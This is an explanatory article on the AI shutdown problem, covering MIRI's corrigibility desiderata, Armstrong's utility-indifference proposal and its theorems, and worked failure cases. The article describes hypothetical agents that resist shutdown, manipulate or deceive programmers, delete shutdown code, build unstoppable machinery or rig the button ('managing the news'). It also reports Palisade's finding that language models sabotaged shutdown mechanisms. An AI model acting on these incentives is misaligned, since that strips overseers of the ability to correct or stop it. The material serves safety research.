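# The Shutdown Problem: Corrigibility Desiderata, the MIRI Utility-Indifference Proposal and Its Successors

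## What is the shutdown problem, and what are its five desiderata?

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable artificial agent that stops when its operators press a shutdown button, does not interfere with their decision to press it, and pursues its task competently the rest of the time. It is a problem in AI safety, and work on it draws mainly on decision theory. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave the problem the form in which researchers still discuss it. They called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction, using a word that Robert Miles had suggested the year before. They treated shutdown as the crudest kind of correction and, though they had no solution, listed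 five desiderata, or conditions that a solution should meet.

Most existing software does not raise this problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, with an imagined agent called Robot. MuZero has no information about its operators' power to switch it off and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on the operators. Robot has this information and can disable its off-switch, so whether it shuts down also depends on its goals. Soares and colleagues similarly see the problem arising when an agent can consider removing the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

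### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The agent in these arguments is an expected-utility maximizer. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank better. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the action is to lead to each outcome. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. This way of modelling AI systems spread in the 2000s, when, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, work on AI risk turned from speculation to the tools of decision theory. Words such as "wants" and "prefers" are shorthand here, since, as Thornley notes, the agent only has to act as if it had a goal.

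Suppose an agent's utility is the number of stamps it collects in a day, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off at noon. It collects 100 stamps if it runs all day and 40 if it stops at noon, so leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. Disabling the switch in the morning takes time and reduces the total by 10 stamps, but the agent then runs all day and ends with 90, so an agent that maximizes expected utility disables the switch. It does so only to collect more stamps, since its utility gives no value to survival. The same reasoning applies to anything the agent can produce more of by running longer. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, makes this point with smiles and paperclips. It adds that a hard-coded shutdown routine gives little protection, because an agent that can edit its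 own code and predict how the routine will affect the paperclip count has a reason to delete it.

The same argument applies to changes in the agent's goal. If the programmers rewrote the stamp collector to collect bottle caps, there would be fewer stamps in the future. The agent judges that future by its present utility function, so it has a reason to resist the change. Stephen Omohundro had named this tendency "goal-content integrity" in 2008. Soares and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the agent understands what its programmers intended. An agent that maximizes U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function U* still ranks its options by U, so it has a reason to hide the discrepancy from them.

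Researchers dispute how well this picture fits real systems. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints MIRI's recent case, argues that humans, states, corporations and today's language models all depart from the axioms of expected-utility theory, and that conclusions resting on those axioms deserve little confidence. Commenters there also discuss experiments by Palisade Research, which reported that language models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Neel Nanda, who investigated, attributed this mostly to the models' confusion about what their instructions required. A Palisade employee replied that some models subverted shutdown even after many explicit instructions about what took priority. The dispute is over how closely a given system resembles the maximizers that the 2015 results are about, not over the stamp arithmetic.

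### Four marks of corrigibility, and two remedies that fall short

Soares and colleagues began with a broad description of a corrigible agent, which must meet at least four requirements. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct the system as the system modifies itself or builds new agents. The repair requirement has had less support than the others. Arbital's *Corrigibility* treats rebuilding a broken button as a stronger, optional form, because operators might prefer an agent that stays passive about its own shutdown to one that helps.

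The 2015 paper rejects two obvious remedies. The first is to leave the agent uncertain about its own utility function, so that it can learn from its programmers' objections. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to steer it by voicing their dissatisfaction. This agent has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. In Arbital's version, it gives people opiates, meets resistance, and switches to stimulants, but it doesn't let anyone turn it off to stop the drugging. Its uncertainty is confined to the formula that the programmers wrote, so resolving that uncertainty doesn't correct their mistake in choosing the formula.

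The other remedy adds penalties to the utility function for deceiving the programmers, blocking the shutdown button, or building agents without one. The agent still has an incentive to deceive, so it gains by finding a way to influence its programmers that the written definition of "deception" misses. Soares and colleagues would object to building an agent that searches for such loopholes even if it never found one. They compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They want an agent in which the incentive never arises.

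Both rejections rest on examples and engineering judgment rather than proof. The paper claims only that, at a very early stage of the subject, these approaches seemed unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility.

### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, a Future of Humanity Institute technical report, Armstrong (2010) had already described a way to remove the incentive to resist shutdown. He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. This precaution fails because a capable AI would plan to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as highly as defecting successfully, seizing the detonator would add a step that could go wrong and bring no gain, so the AI would most likely defect with the detonator still in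 working order.

To do this, Armstrong chose a chance event X that decides whether the explosives go off. He then shifted the utility of the worlds where X happens so that their average utility equaled that of the worlds where it does not. This shift was a precursor of the 2015 correction term. The method requires access to the AI's utility function, but it can be applied without understanding what the function rewards. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probability stays constant. He also warned that an AI that redesigns itself might undermine this indifference, and that preserving it would take great care.

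Commenting on Armstrong's LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one reader described an agent, indifferent to dying, that buys a lottery ticket and commits itself to dying if the ticket loses. The plan looks excellent to the agent because it has won in every world where it survives. Armstrong answered that his formula compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement X. By then the agent has already lost the lottery in both branches, so the adjustment cannot credit it with a win. The reader conceded, but the reply depends on the agent being unable to affect the odds of X. If X is instead people pressing a button, and the agent can influence whether they press it, the lottery objection applies again.

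Arbital credits the report as the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. By January 2015, Armstrong had also applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people (*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, 2015). Such an agent's current values give it a motive to manipulate what it learns. *Corrigibility*, presented at the same conference in Austin, Texas, applied indifference to an agent with a shutdown button.

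### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues say they did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real machine based on their formulas. The button was a model simple enough to analyse that still showed the difficulties of corrigibility. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an undated online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the textbook exercise of a perfect sphere rolling down a perfectly smooth slope, and say that anyone who cannot solve the simple case will not solve the realistic one. They also regret the name. They say "preference-learning problem" would have been better, because the underlying question was how an agent could take one more yes-or-no answer about its preferences from people without tampering with the answer or with the machinery that receives it.

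The model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action a₁ from a finite set. Then the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent makes a single observation o. Press is the set of possible observations that show the button has been pressed. Last, the agent takes a second action a₂. The utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence.

The agent plans backwards. For each first action and each observation it works out which second action would score highest; call that one a₂*. It then chooses the first action with the greatest expected utility:

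E[U ; a₁] = Σ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, a₂*)

The sum runs over all observations, and p(o ; a₁) is the probability of observing o after taking a₁. Every problem with the button arises because this probability depends on the first action. The agent can lower the chance of Press by hiding the button, charming the programmers, or breaking the sensor that registers the press. Breaking the sensor works because Press is defined by what the agent observes.

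The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N, the normal one, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and they want a button because it may be flawed. U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues admit that assuming a ready-made U_S is unrealistic. An agent partway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately gave up control of its heavy machinery, and it might need to stay active for days if told to dismantle what it had built. The model sets this difficulty aside, leaving the problem of how to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that makes the agent behave well around the button.

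The analysis relies throughout on conditional expectation, which is an average taken only over the cases where some condition holds. Suppose that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and that the programmers tend to press the button after tails. In eight typical runs, the coin lands heads four times, with no presses, and tails four times, with three presses. The average of U_N over all eight runs is 40/8 = 5. Over the five runs without a press it is 40/5 = 8, and over the three runs with a press it is 0. The coin is still fair, and the average given no press is higher only because it excludes the three tails runs that ended in a press.

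### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues state their conditions as requirements on U, the combined function. Each condition appears below with an example of a person violating it.

- D1: U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button. A taxi driver breaks D1 when the passenger says "stop here" and he drives on to the address he was first given.
- D2: U must not give the agent an incentive to prevent the press. A builder who suspects that the client is about to cancel, and stops answering the phone, breaks D2. He would obey the order, and he makes sure that it never reaches him.
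- D3: U must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way. An employee with a generous severance clause breaks D3 by behaving so badly that the firm dismisses him.
- D4: U must give the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. A contractor who downs tools when told to, while the crew he hired goes on digging because nobody gave them the client's number, breaks D4.
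- D5: Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N. A night watchman who would leave at a word, but who sleeps through every shift, breaks D5.

Without D5, the list would be easy to satisfy, since a machine that does nothing before or after the button is pressed meets the other four. Thornley argues that usefulness matters in practice because, if the only agents that accept shutdown are useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that do not accept it. D5 is also the least precise of the five, because "otherwise" could mean that the agent should plan as if the world had no button or as if the button were there but did nothing.

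Unlike the four marks, the five desiderata do not require the agent to repair broken safety measures, and they rule out deception only where it affects the button or what happens after a press. They do require the agent to be good at its job, which none of the four marks does. In Thornley's shorter restatement, the agent shuts down on command, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This leaves out successors, which Thornley assigns to the wider notion of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues considered the five a minimum and said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves.

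It is hard to write a utility function that satisfies both D2 and D3. The obvious construction scores the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. If shutting down scores lower than carrying on, the agent gains by preventing the press. If it scores higher, the agent gains by causing the press, perhaps by doing something alarming enough that the programmers decide to shut it down. To remove both incentives, the two scores must be equal and stay equal whatever the agent does or learns before the programmers decide.

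## How does the 2015 utility-indifference proposal work?

The utility-indifference proposal gives the agent the utility function U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed and U_S if it is, and adds a correction to U_S that makes the two cases equal in expected utility. Soares and colleagues first analyzed an agent without this correction that receives a fixed reward for shutting down. They proved that if this reward falls outside certain limits, the agent will give up some utility to interfere with the button.

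### A fixed reward for shutting down

In the simplest version of the model, the agent observes only whether the programmers press the button. If they do, U_S gives the agent a reward c for shutting down and less for doing anything else. The agent therefore shuts down after a press, which satisfies D1.

On its own, U_S represents the same preferences whether the two amounts are 1 and 0 or 1,000 and 999, because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which option ranks highest. The size of c matters once U_S is combined with U_N, because the agent can then compare a future with a press, worth c, to a future without one.

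Let v_N(a₁) be the U_N that the agent obtains after the first action a₁ if nobody presses the button and it goes on to take its best second action. The expected utility of a₁ is then

E[U ; a₁] = p(no press ; a₁) · v_N(a₁) + p(press ; a₁) · c

Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. The default is to do its work, with a v_N of 10 and a 0.5 chance of a press. The preventing action is to spend time talking the programmers out of pressing, which lowers v_N to 8 and the chance of a press to 0.1. The causing action is to alarm them, which lowers v_N to 9 and raises the chance of a press to 0.9. The expected utilities are 5 + 0.5c for the default, 7.2 + 0.1c for preventing and 0.9 + 0.9c for causing.

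| First action | v_N | Chance of a press | Expected utility, c = 3 | Expected utility, c = 8 | Expected utility, c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Preventing | 8 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Causing | 9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 11.7 |

The agent prefers preventing the button press to the default when 7.2 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, that is, when c < 5.5. It prefers causing the press to the default when 0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c, that is, when c > 10.25. It prefers the default, doing its work without interfering with the button, only when c is between those two values.

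### Theorems 1 and 2

Theorem 1 generalizes the lower limit. Take any action that has a lower v_N than the default and also a lower chance of a press. Call its v_N v, the amount of v_N it gives up k, and the amount by which it lowers the chance of a press d. Let q be the chance of no press under the default. The default is worth q(v + k) + (1 − q)c, and the preventing action is worth (q + d)v + (1 − q − d)c. Subtracting the first from the second gives

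E[U ; preventing] − E[U ; default] = d(v − c) − qk

The term d(v − c) is the agent's gain from escaping a press that would otherwise have come, and qk is its waste in the cases where no press was coming. However large the waste, the gain exceeds it when c is below v − qk/d, which in the example is 8 − (0.5 × 2)/0.4 = 5.5.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, and the paper leaves its proof to the reader. If an action has a v_N of w, gives up k, and raises the chance of a press by d, its advantage over the default is d(c − w) − qk. This is positive when c exceeds w + qk/d, or 9 + (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 10.25. Above that threshold, the agent gives up some U_N for a better chance of the shutdown reward.

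Soares and colleagues did not offer these conditions as a definition of manipulation. An agent might give up some v_N by putting extra effort into making a new subagent obey shutdown commands, and this might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button, but nobody would object to it. Other actions manipulate the programmers without giving up any v_N, and the theorems do not cover them.

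Neither proof relies on anything specific to shutdown, as *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* shows with the example of a gambler. A gamble that pays $100 or $10 on a coin toss is worth $55 on average. The gambler should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 in return for a 75% chance of winning it, because the gamble is then worth $70. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the gambler gets a red box or a blue box, each holding $100. Taking $10 out of the blue box to raise the chance of the red one to 75% reduces the average from $100 to $97.50. The gambler has no reason to pay for a change in the odds when both outcomes are worth the same.

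### The safe range narrows as manipulation gets cheaper

The safe range in the example is fairly wide, from 5.5 to 10.25, because the agent must give up a lot of v_N to interfere. Suppose the agent becomes more persuasive, so that preventing and causing a press each give up only 0.1 of v_N and change the chance of a press as much as before. The thresholds move to 9.9 − 0.125 = 9.775 and 9.9 + 0.125 = 10.025, and the width of the safe range falls from 4.75 to 0.25. As the amount given up approaches zero, both thresholds approach 10. A reward that was safe can therefore become unsafe as the agent grows more persuasive, even if its utility function stays the same.

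In this simple case, Soares and colleagues set c equal to the highest U_N available without a press, which is 10. The expected utility of every action is then an average of 10 and a number no greater than 10, so no action can beat the default. But interference may lower expected utility only slightly, or not at all. The causing action gives up a full unit of v_N, yet it is worth 9.9, only 0.1 less than the default. A variant that made the press certain would tie with the default, however much v_N it gave up.

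Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated the same balancing problem over many steps. The agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop their production. After that the reward for a petrol car is −2, so the agent switches to electric cars. If the agent does not interfere, the press comes at the end of the sixth step. It can build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. When the reward for an electric car after the press was set below 2, the agent lobbied for a later press. Above 2 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly and learns nothing, so these runs illustrate the theorems but are not evidence about trained systems.

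The same kind of imbalance can arise without a button. In his 2015 paper on value learning, Armstrong imagines an agent that gives equal odds to two moral theories, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it predicts that its programmers will answer "cake" if it asks them which theory is right. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5 because each counts at half weight, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would prefer to ask.

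Holtman points out that designers who set the balance by hand must also know the right number before they start the agent. If they wait until the button is pressed to choose it, the agent can lobby over the number as well. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent compute the balancing amount itself.

### Deriving the correction term

The full proposal allows richer observations, which can include other facts as well as the state of the button, and any U_S that rewards shutting down. U_S may also depend on the first action, for example on whether the agent built a machine that cannot stop. With several possible observations in each case, v_N(a₁) becomes the expected U_N of a₁ given no press, and v_S(a₁) is the expected U_S of a₁ given a press. The combined function is

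U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

Soares and colleagues choose f so that, after each possible first action, the agent expects the same utility in the two cases. The expected utility given no press is v_N(a₁). Given a press it is v_S(a₁) + f(a₁), because f(a₁) is the same number for every observation and every second action. Setting the two equal and solving for f gives

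f(a₁) = E[U_N given no press ; a₁] − E[U_S given Press ; a₁] = v_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁)

The formula has two parts. The bonus, v_N(a₁), gives the agent after a press the utility it would have expected without one, so it gains nothing by preventing the press. The penalty, −v_S(a₁), subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it gains nothing by causing the press. The shift Armstrong described in 2010 has the same two parts but uses one utility function throughout, whereas the 2015 version changes from U_N to U_S at the press.

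The definition looks circular. To compute v_S(a₁), the agent must know which second action it would take after a press. That depends on U, and U contains f. But f(a₁) adds the same amount to every second action, so it cannot change which of them ranks highest. The agent can therefore work in this order:

1. For each first action and each observation, find the best second action, using U_N if there was no press and U_S if there was.
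2. Average the results to get v_N(a₁) and v_S(a₁).
3. Subtract to get f(a₁).
4. Choose the first action with the highest expected U.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write the proposal as an algorithm in the same order and describe f as a compensatory reward.

The formula requires that, after any first action, the button could still be either pressed or not pressed. If a first action makes a press impossible, v_S(a₁) is an average over no cases and is undefined. Armstrong noted in 2010 that an AI certain of the outcome of his chance event would have to divide zero by zero, which was another reason he preferred a quantum measurement. Carey and Everitt avoid the problem by assuming that each instruction has some chance of occurring whatever the agent does.

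### Why the correction must keep up with events

A correction that is right when the agent starts can soon become wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. Its prospects without a press are now much better than when the correction was set, so it has a reason to prevent the press. After a large loss, it has a reason to cause one. In the three-action example, suppose good news multiplies every v_N by ten. The safe range for a fixed reward becomes 55 to 102.5, so a c of 10 now leads the agent to prevent the press. If bad news instead divides every v_N by ten, the range becomes 0.55 to 1.025, and the same c leads the agent to cause the press.

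*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with another casino game. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A red box holds $50, the average of the two. The gambler gets the blue box unless somebody presses a button, in which case he gets the red box. While the coin is covered, the gambler has no reason to care about the button. If the attendant then uncovers tails, the gambler should press it, and if the attendant uncovers heads, the gambler should keep anyone from pressing it. The attendant could remove both incentives by changing the contents of the red box to match the blue box after revealing the coin.

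In the three-step model, f depends only on the first action. Soares and colleagues say that with more steps, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that could have occurred by some point. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines such a correction for an agent that changes from one reward function to another at a set time. At the change, the agent receives the reward it could still have expected under the old function minus the reward it expects under the new one, both computed from the history so far.

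In one example, a robot at a concert venue first hands out wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot adds the rewards for the two jobs together, it gives everyone a wristband, because this is worth 0.99 per attendee on average, against about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. With the correction, the extra drinks raise the bar reward and the penalty by the same amount, so the robot goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. At the bar, it still serves anyone wearing one.

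Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a dilemma that arises when the correction is recomputed over time. If the agent's current utility function contains only today's correction, the agent disapproves of the different correction its future self will use and has a reason to prevent the change. If the function already includes all future corrections, the agent stays consistent, but it no longer counts damage to its prospects after the shutdown button is pressed, because any action that lowers those prospects also raises the correction it will receive. The 2015 formula includes all future corrections.

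### Theorems 3 to 5

**Theorem 3.** *After the button is pressed, the agent chooses its second action as a U_S maximizer would.* The agent has already taken its first action, so f(a₁) is a fixed number. Adding it to every option leaves their order unchanged, so the agent picks the option U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down. The proposal therefore meets D1. Nalisnick stresses in the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem* that the agent is indifferent to shutdown only when it chooses its first action, and strictly prefers to shut down when it chooses its second.

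**Theorem 4.** *Of two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher v_N.* Given no press, its expected utility is v_N(a₁) by definition. Given a press, it is

v_S(a₁) + f(a₁) = v_S(a₁) + v_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁) = v_N(a₁)

If p is the chance of a press after a₁, the overall expected utility is (1 − p) · v_N(a₁) + p · v_N(a₁), which equals v_N(a₁). This depends on neither p nor v_S, so the agent will not give up any v_N to change the chance of a press.

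In the three-action example, let U_S give 3 for shutting down, the reward that led the agent to prevent the press in the plain mixture. The corrections are 7 for the default, 5 for preventing the press and 6 for causing it. With or without a press, the agent's totals for these actions are then 10, 8 and 9 respectively, so these are also their expected utilities. If U_S gives 12 instead, the corrections become −2, −4 and −3, and the totals stay the same. The designers no longer have to find the right c, and causing the press now scores 1 less than the default, which is the full amount of v_N it gives up. The ranking would also stay the same if the agent became more persuasive, because the default would still have the highest v_N.

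**Theorem 5.** *The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximizer would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does, it also chooses its second action as a U_N maximizer would.* A U_N maximizer with that belief would maximize the average of U_N over only the unpressed cases, which is v_N. By Theorem 4, the indifferent agent also maximizes v_N. The claim about the second action holds because U is defined as U_N when nobody presses the button.

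The *Pedagogical Guide* illustrates this with a third game. The gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box. The attendant then adjusts the blue box to match the red one and tosses a coin to decide which box the gambler gets. A gambler who puts $60 in the red box gets $60 however the coin lands, so the best plan is to put all $100 there, as if the gambler were certain to get the red box.

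Armstrong and O'Rourke call this behaviour "effective disbelief". An agent certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that is unsure about the coin but receives the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads, since its bets make no difference in that case. Their theorem covers only events whose probability the agent cannot affect, and the agent can affect the probability of the press. A fixed reward after the press leads back to the plain mixture and its two thresholds. The correction f produces the same disbelief about the press because f changes with the first action.

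The indifferent agent does not hold a false belief. In the example, it still predicts a 0.5 chance of a press under the default, and it shuts down when the button is pressed. The prediction has no effect on how it ranks its first actions. Soares and colleagues conclude that the proposal meets D5 on a suitable reading of "otherwise", but Theorem 4 also leads to the proposal's failures on D2, D3 and D4.

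## Which desiderata does the proposal fail, and why?

The utility-indifference proposal fails D2, D3 and D4 because, by Theorem 4, the agent ranks its first actions on v_N alone. It fails D4 because v_N leaves out everything that happens after a press, so the agent has no reason to prepare for one and will give up nothing to keep the machines it builds stoppable. It fails D2 and D3 because v_N is an average over only the cases without a press, and the agent can raise that average by controlling the circumstances in which someone presses the button, which changes the cases included.

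### The machinery case

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent starting a construction project in which software written by the agent will control all the heavy machinery. The agent can include a routine that safely halts the machinery when someone presses the shutdown button, or leave the routine out and save a little time and computing power.

Suppose that stoppable machinery has a v_N of 100 and a v_S of 0. Unstoppable machinery is slightly cheaper to produce, so its v_N is 101, but after a press it would keep running with nobody in control, and its v_S is −1,000. Because v_S already assumes the best available second action, −1,000 is the result after the agent has done all it can to limit the damage. The corrections are

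f(unstoppable) = 101 − (−1,000) = 1,101

f(stoppable) = 100 − 0 = 100

| First action | v_N | v_S | f | Expected total without a press | Expected total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build unstoppable machinery | 101 | −1,000 | 1,101 | 101 | 101 |
| Build stoppable machinery | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent builds the unstoppable machinery. It expects to gain 1 by doing so, even if somebody presses the button and the machinery keeps running, because the correction offsets the whole loss and adds the unit that the agent saved. A harsher U_S would not help. If v_S were −1,000,000, the correction would be 1,000,101, and the total after a press would still be 101.

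**Theorem 6.** *Suppose that one first action has a higher v_N than another by ε and a lower v_S by δ. The agent prefers the action with the higher v_N, however small ε is and however large δ is.* By Theorem 4, the expected utility of each action equals its v_N, so the two differ by ε, and δ does not enter. After a press, the switch to the action with the higher v_N lowers v_S by δ and raises f by ε + δ:

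−δ + (ε + δ) = ε

In the machinery case, ε is 1 and δ is 1,000. The same reasoning applies to the agent's own code and hardware. If its shutdown routine takes up memory that could be used to increase U_N, the agent deletes the routine. If stoppable and unstoppable machinery had the same v_N, the agent would have no preference between them. It would still fail D4, which requires an incentive to build the stoppable kind.

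The plain mixture of U_N and U_S, without the correction, does better here. If p is the chance of a press, unstoppable machinery has an expected utility of 101(1 − p) − 1,000p and stoppable machinery has 100(1 − p). The agent therefore builds the stoppable kind whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. But stoppable machinery gives it 100 without a press and 0 after one, so it has a strong reason to prevent the press. The correction removes that reason, but it also makes the agent indifferent to whether the machinery stops.

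### The minus sign in the correction

Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with the argument that exposed this flaw, and warns more generally to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". A function with its sign reversed rewards whatever the original discouraged. The correction contains −v_S, so it adds 1,000 to the agent's utility for building machinery that U_S rates at −1,000.

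On its own, that term would give the agent a reason to build the most dangerous machinery possible. In the full formula, it only cancels the loss under U_S, so the agent is neutral about the damage and chooses according to v_N. The two amounts cancel only if f uses the agent's own predictions, as Armstrong and O'Rourke require for all their indifference methods. If f instead used an outside estimate of 1,200 for the damage, the agent would expect building the unstoppable kind to yield an extra 200 after a press.

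Armstrong and O'Rourke found that their corrective reward has a related weakness, because an agent could delete it without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full reward expected under the new function, which would leave the agent a small stake in it. In the machinery case, if 99% of v_S is subtracted, the expected totals after a press are 101 − 10 = 91 for unstoppable machinery and 100 for stoppable machinery. If the chance of a press is 0.5, the overall expected utilities are 96 and 100, so the agent builds the stoppable kind.

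The stake also brings back the incentive to interfere with the button. An agent with unstoppable machinery expects 101 without a press and 91 after one. Suppose it can give up 0.2 of v_N to talk the programmers out of pressing, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.05. Building unstoppable machinery and talking the programmers out of pressing is then worth 100.8 − 0.05 × 10 = 100.3, more than the 100 it gets from stoppable machinery. A larger stake would make this plan unattractive, but it would also make the agent willing to give up more of v_N to influence whether the button is pressed.

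The 2015 papers differ on how serious the flaw is. Soares and colleagues consider it hard to repair because the method depends on compensating the agent for utility lost after a press to achieve balance. In the paper on value learning, Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, or might build subagents without it, but suggests that a small tweak may be enough to fix this.

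Soares and colleagues also say that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure but makes the agent take bad gambles. This is hard to reconcile with a lemma in Armstrong's paper. The lemma proves that an agent that now maximizes one utility function, u, and will soon change to another, v, is indifferent between actions that affect only v. If u is U_N and v is U_S, the agent does not care what its machinery will do after the change, so any gain under U_N is enough reason for it to build machinery that cannot be stopped. Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this a feature of the setup because indifference requires it, but grants that it may be undesirable.

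### What should an agent pay to stay stoppable?

The machinery case also shows that D4 and D5 conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer before the press must choose 101 over 100, whatever formula produces this behaviour. Soares and colleagues therefore say that requiring exact U_N maximization is directly opposed to D4.

Because of the word "otherwise", D5 could be read as requiring the agent to maximize U_N only among actions that keep all its machines stoppable. The agent would then accept 100 and satisfy both desiderata. But real machinery is never certain to stop, so the agent would still need to know how much time and effort to put into making it more reliable. Soares and colleagues raise this question but leave it open.

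There has to be a limit on how much v_N an agent will give up to make shutdown more reliable. Suppose the machinery has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to stop, and each inspection lowers v_N by 1 unit and makes a failure ten times less likely. The chance falls to 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000, but never reaches zero. Without a limit, the agent would keep inspecting and never build anything. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that uses valuable resources to repeatedly check that it could shut down. They call this a "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for behaviour that follows the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose.

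Limiting how much U_N the agent gives up to stay stoppable requires an exchange rate between U_N and U_S. If a failure to stop lowers U_S by 1,000, the first inspection reduces the expected loss after a press by 9, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.09. At a rate of one to one, only the first inspection reduces that loss by more than the U_N it uses up. But multiplying U_S by ten leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, and the second inspection would then reduce the loss by 9, which is enough to justify it. Neither utility function determines the rate, so the designers have to choose it. If they let the chance of a press determine how much U_S counts, they return to the plain mixture, in which the agent can make stoppability matter less by making a press less likely.

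Commenters on *Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* (2023), a forum post written for an AI alignment prize, discuss giving up either D4 or D5. One would keep D4 because it makes the system safer, while D5 makes it behave more like the original unsafe system. Another agrees but considers D4 harder to formalize, and proposes first finding a theory of agents that meet D1, D2, D3 and D5, then applying it to every subagent. The first commenter replies that an agent allowed to build only corrigible subagents might do best by "being a rock". D5 was meant to exclude such useless but obedient machines.

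### The coin case

In this case, Soares and colleagues give an agent a U_N of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or it can build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Suppose that the programmers seldom press the button themselves, and that their decision has nothing to do with the coin. If the agent watches, half of the cases without a press are heads:

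v_N(watch) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, every tails case ends in a press, so the only cases without one are heads:

v_N(arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm, and would give up any amount below 5 to do so. The coin is still fair, so half the time it lands tails and the agent shuts down. But the correction raises the agent's expected total after a press to 10, so it expects 10 however the coin lands. Theorem 4 does not prevent this, because it only guarantees that the agent will not give up v_N to change the chance of a press. Building the arm raises v_N by removing the bad outcomes from the average, without improving any outcome.

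The agent can apply the same method to much longer odds. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 10 million chance of paying 1,000,000, so buying it loses 0.9 on average. If the agent also builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, the plan has a v_N of 999,999. Armstrong's 2010 answer to the lottery objection does not cover this case, because the agent controls the press.

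Soares and colleagues call this behaviour "managing the news". The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Under that theory, people should choose the action they would be most pleased to learn they had taken, even if it does nothing to cause the good outcome. The indifferent agent similarly acts as if a commitment to press the button after tails made tails less likely. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but leave the idea to later work.

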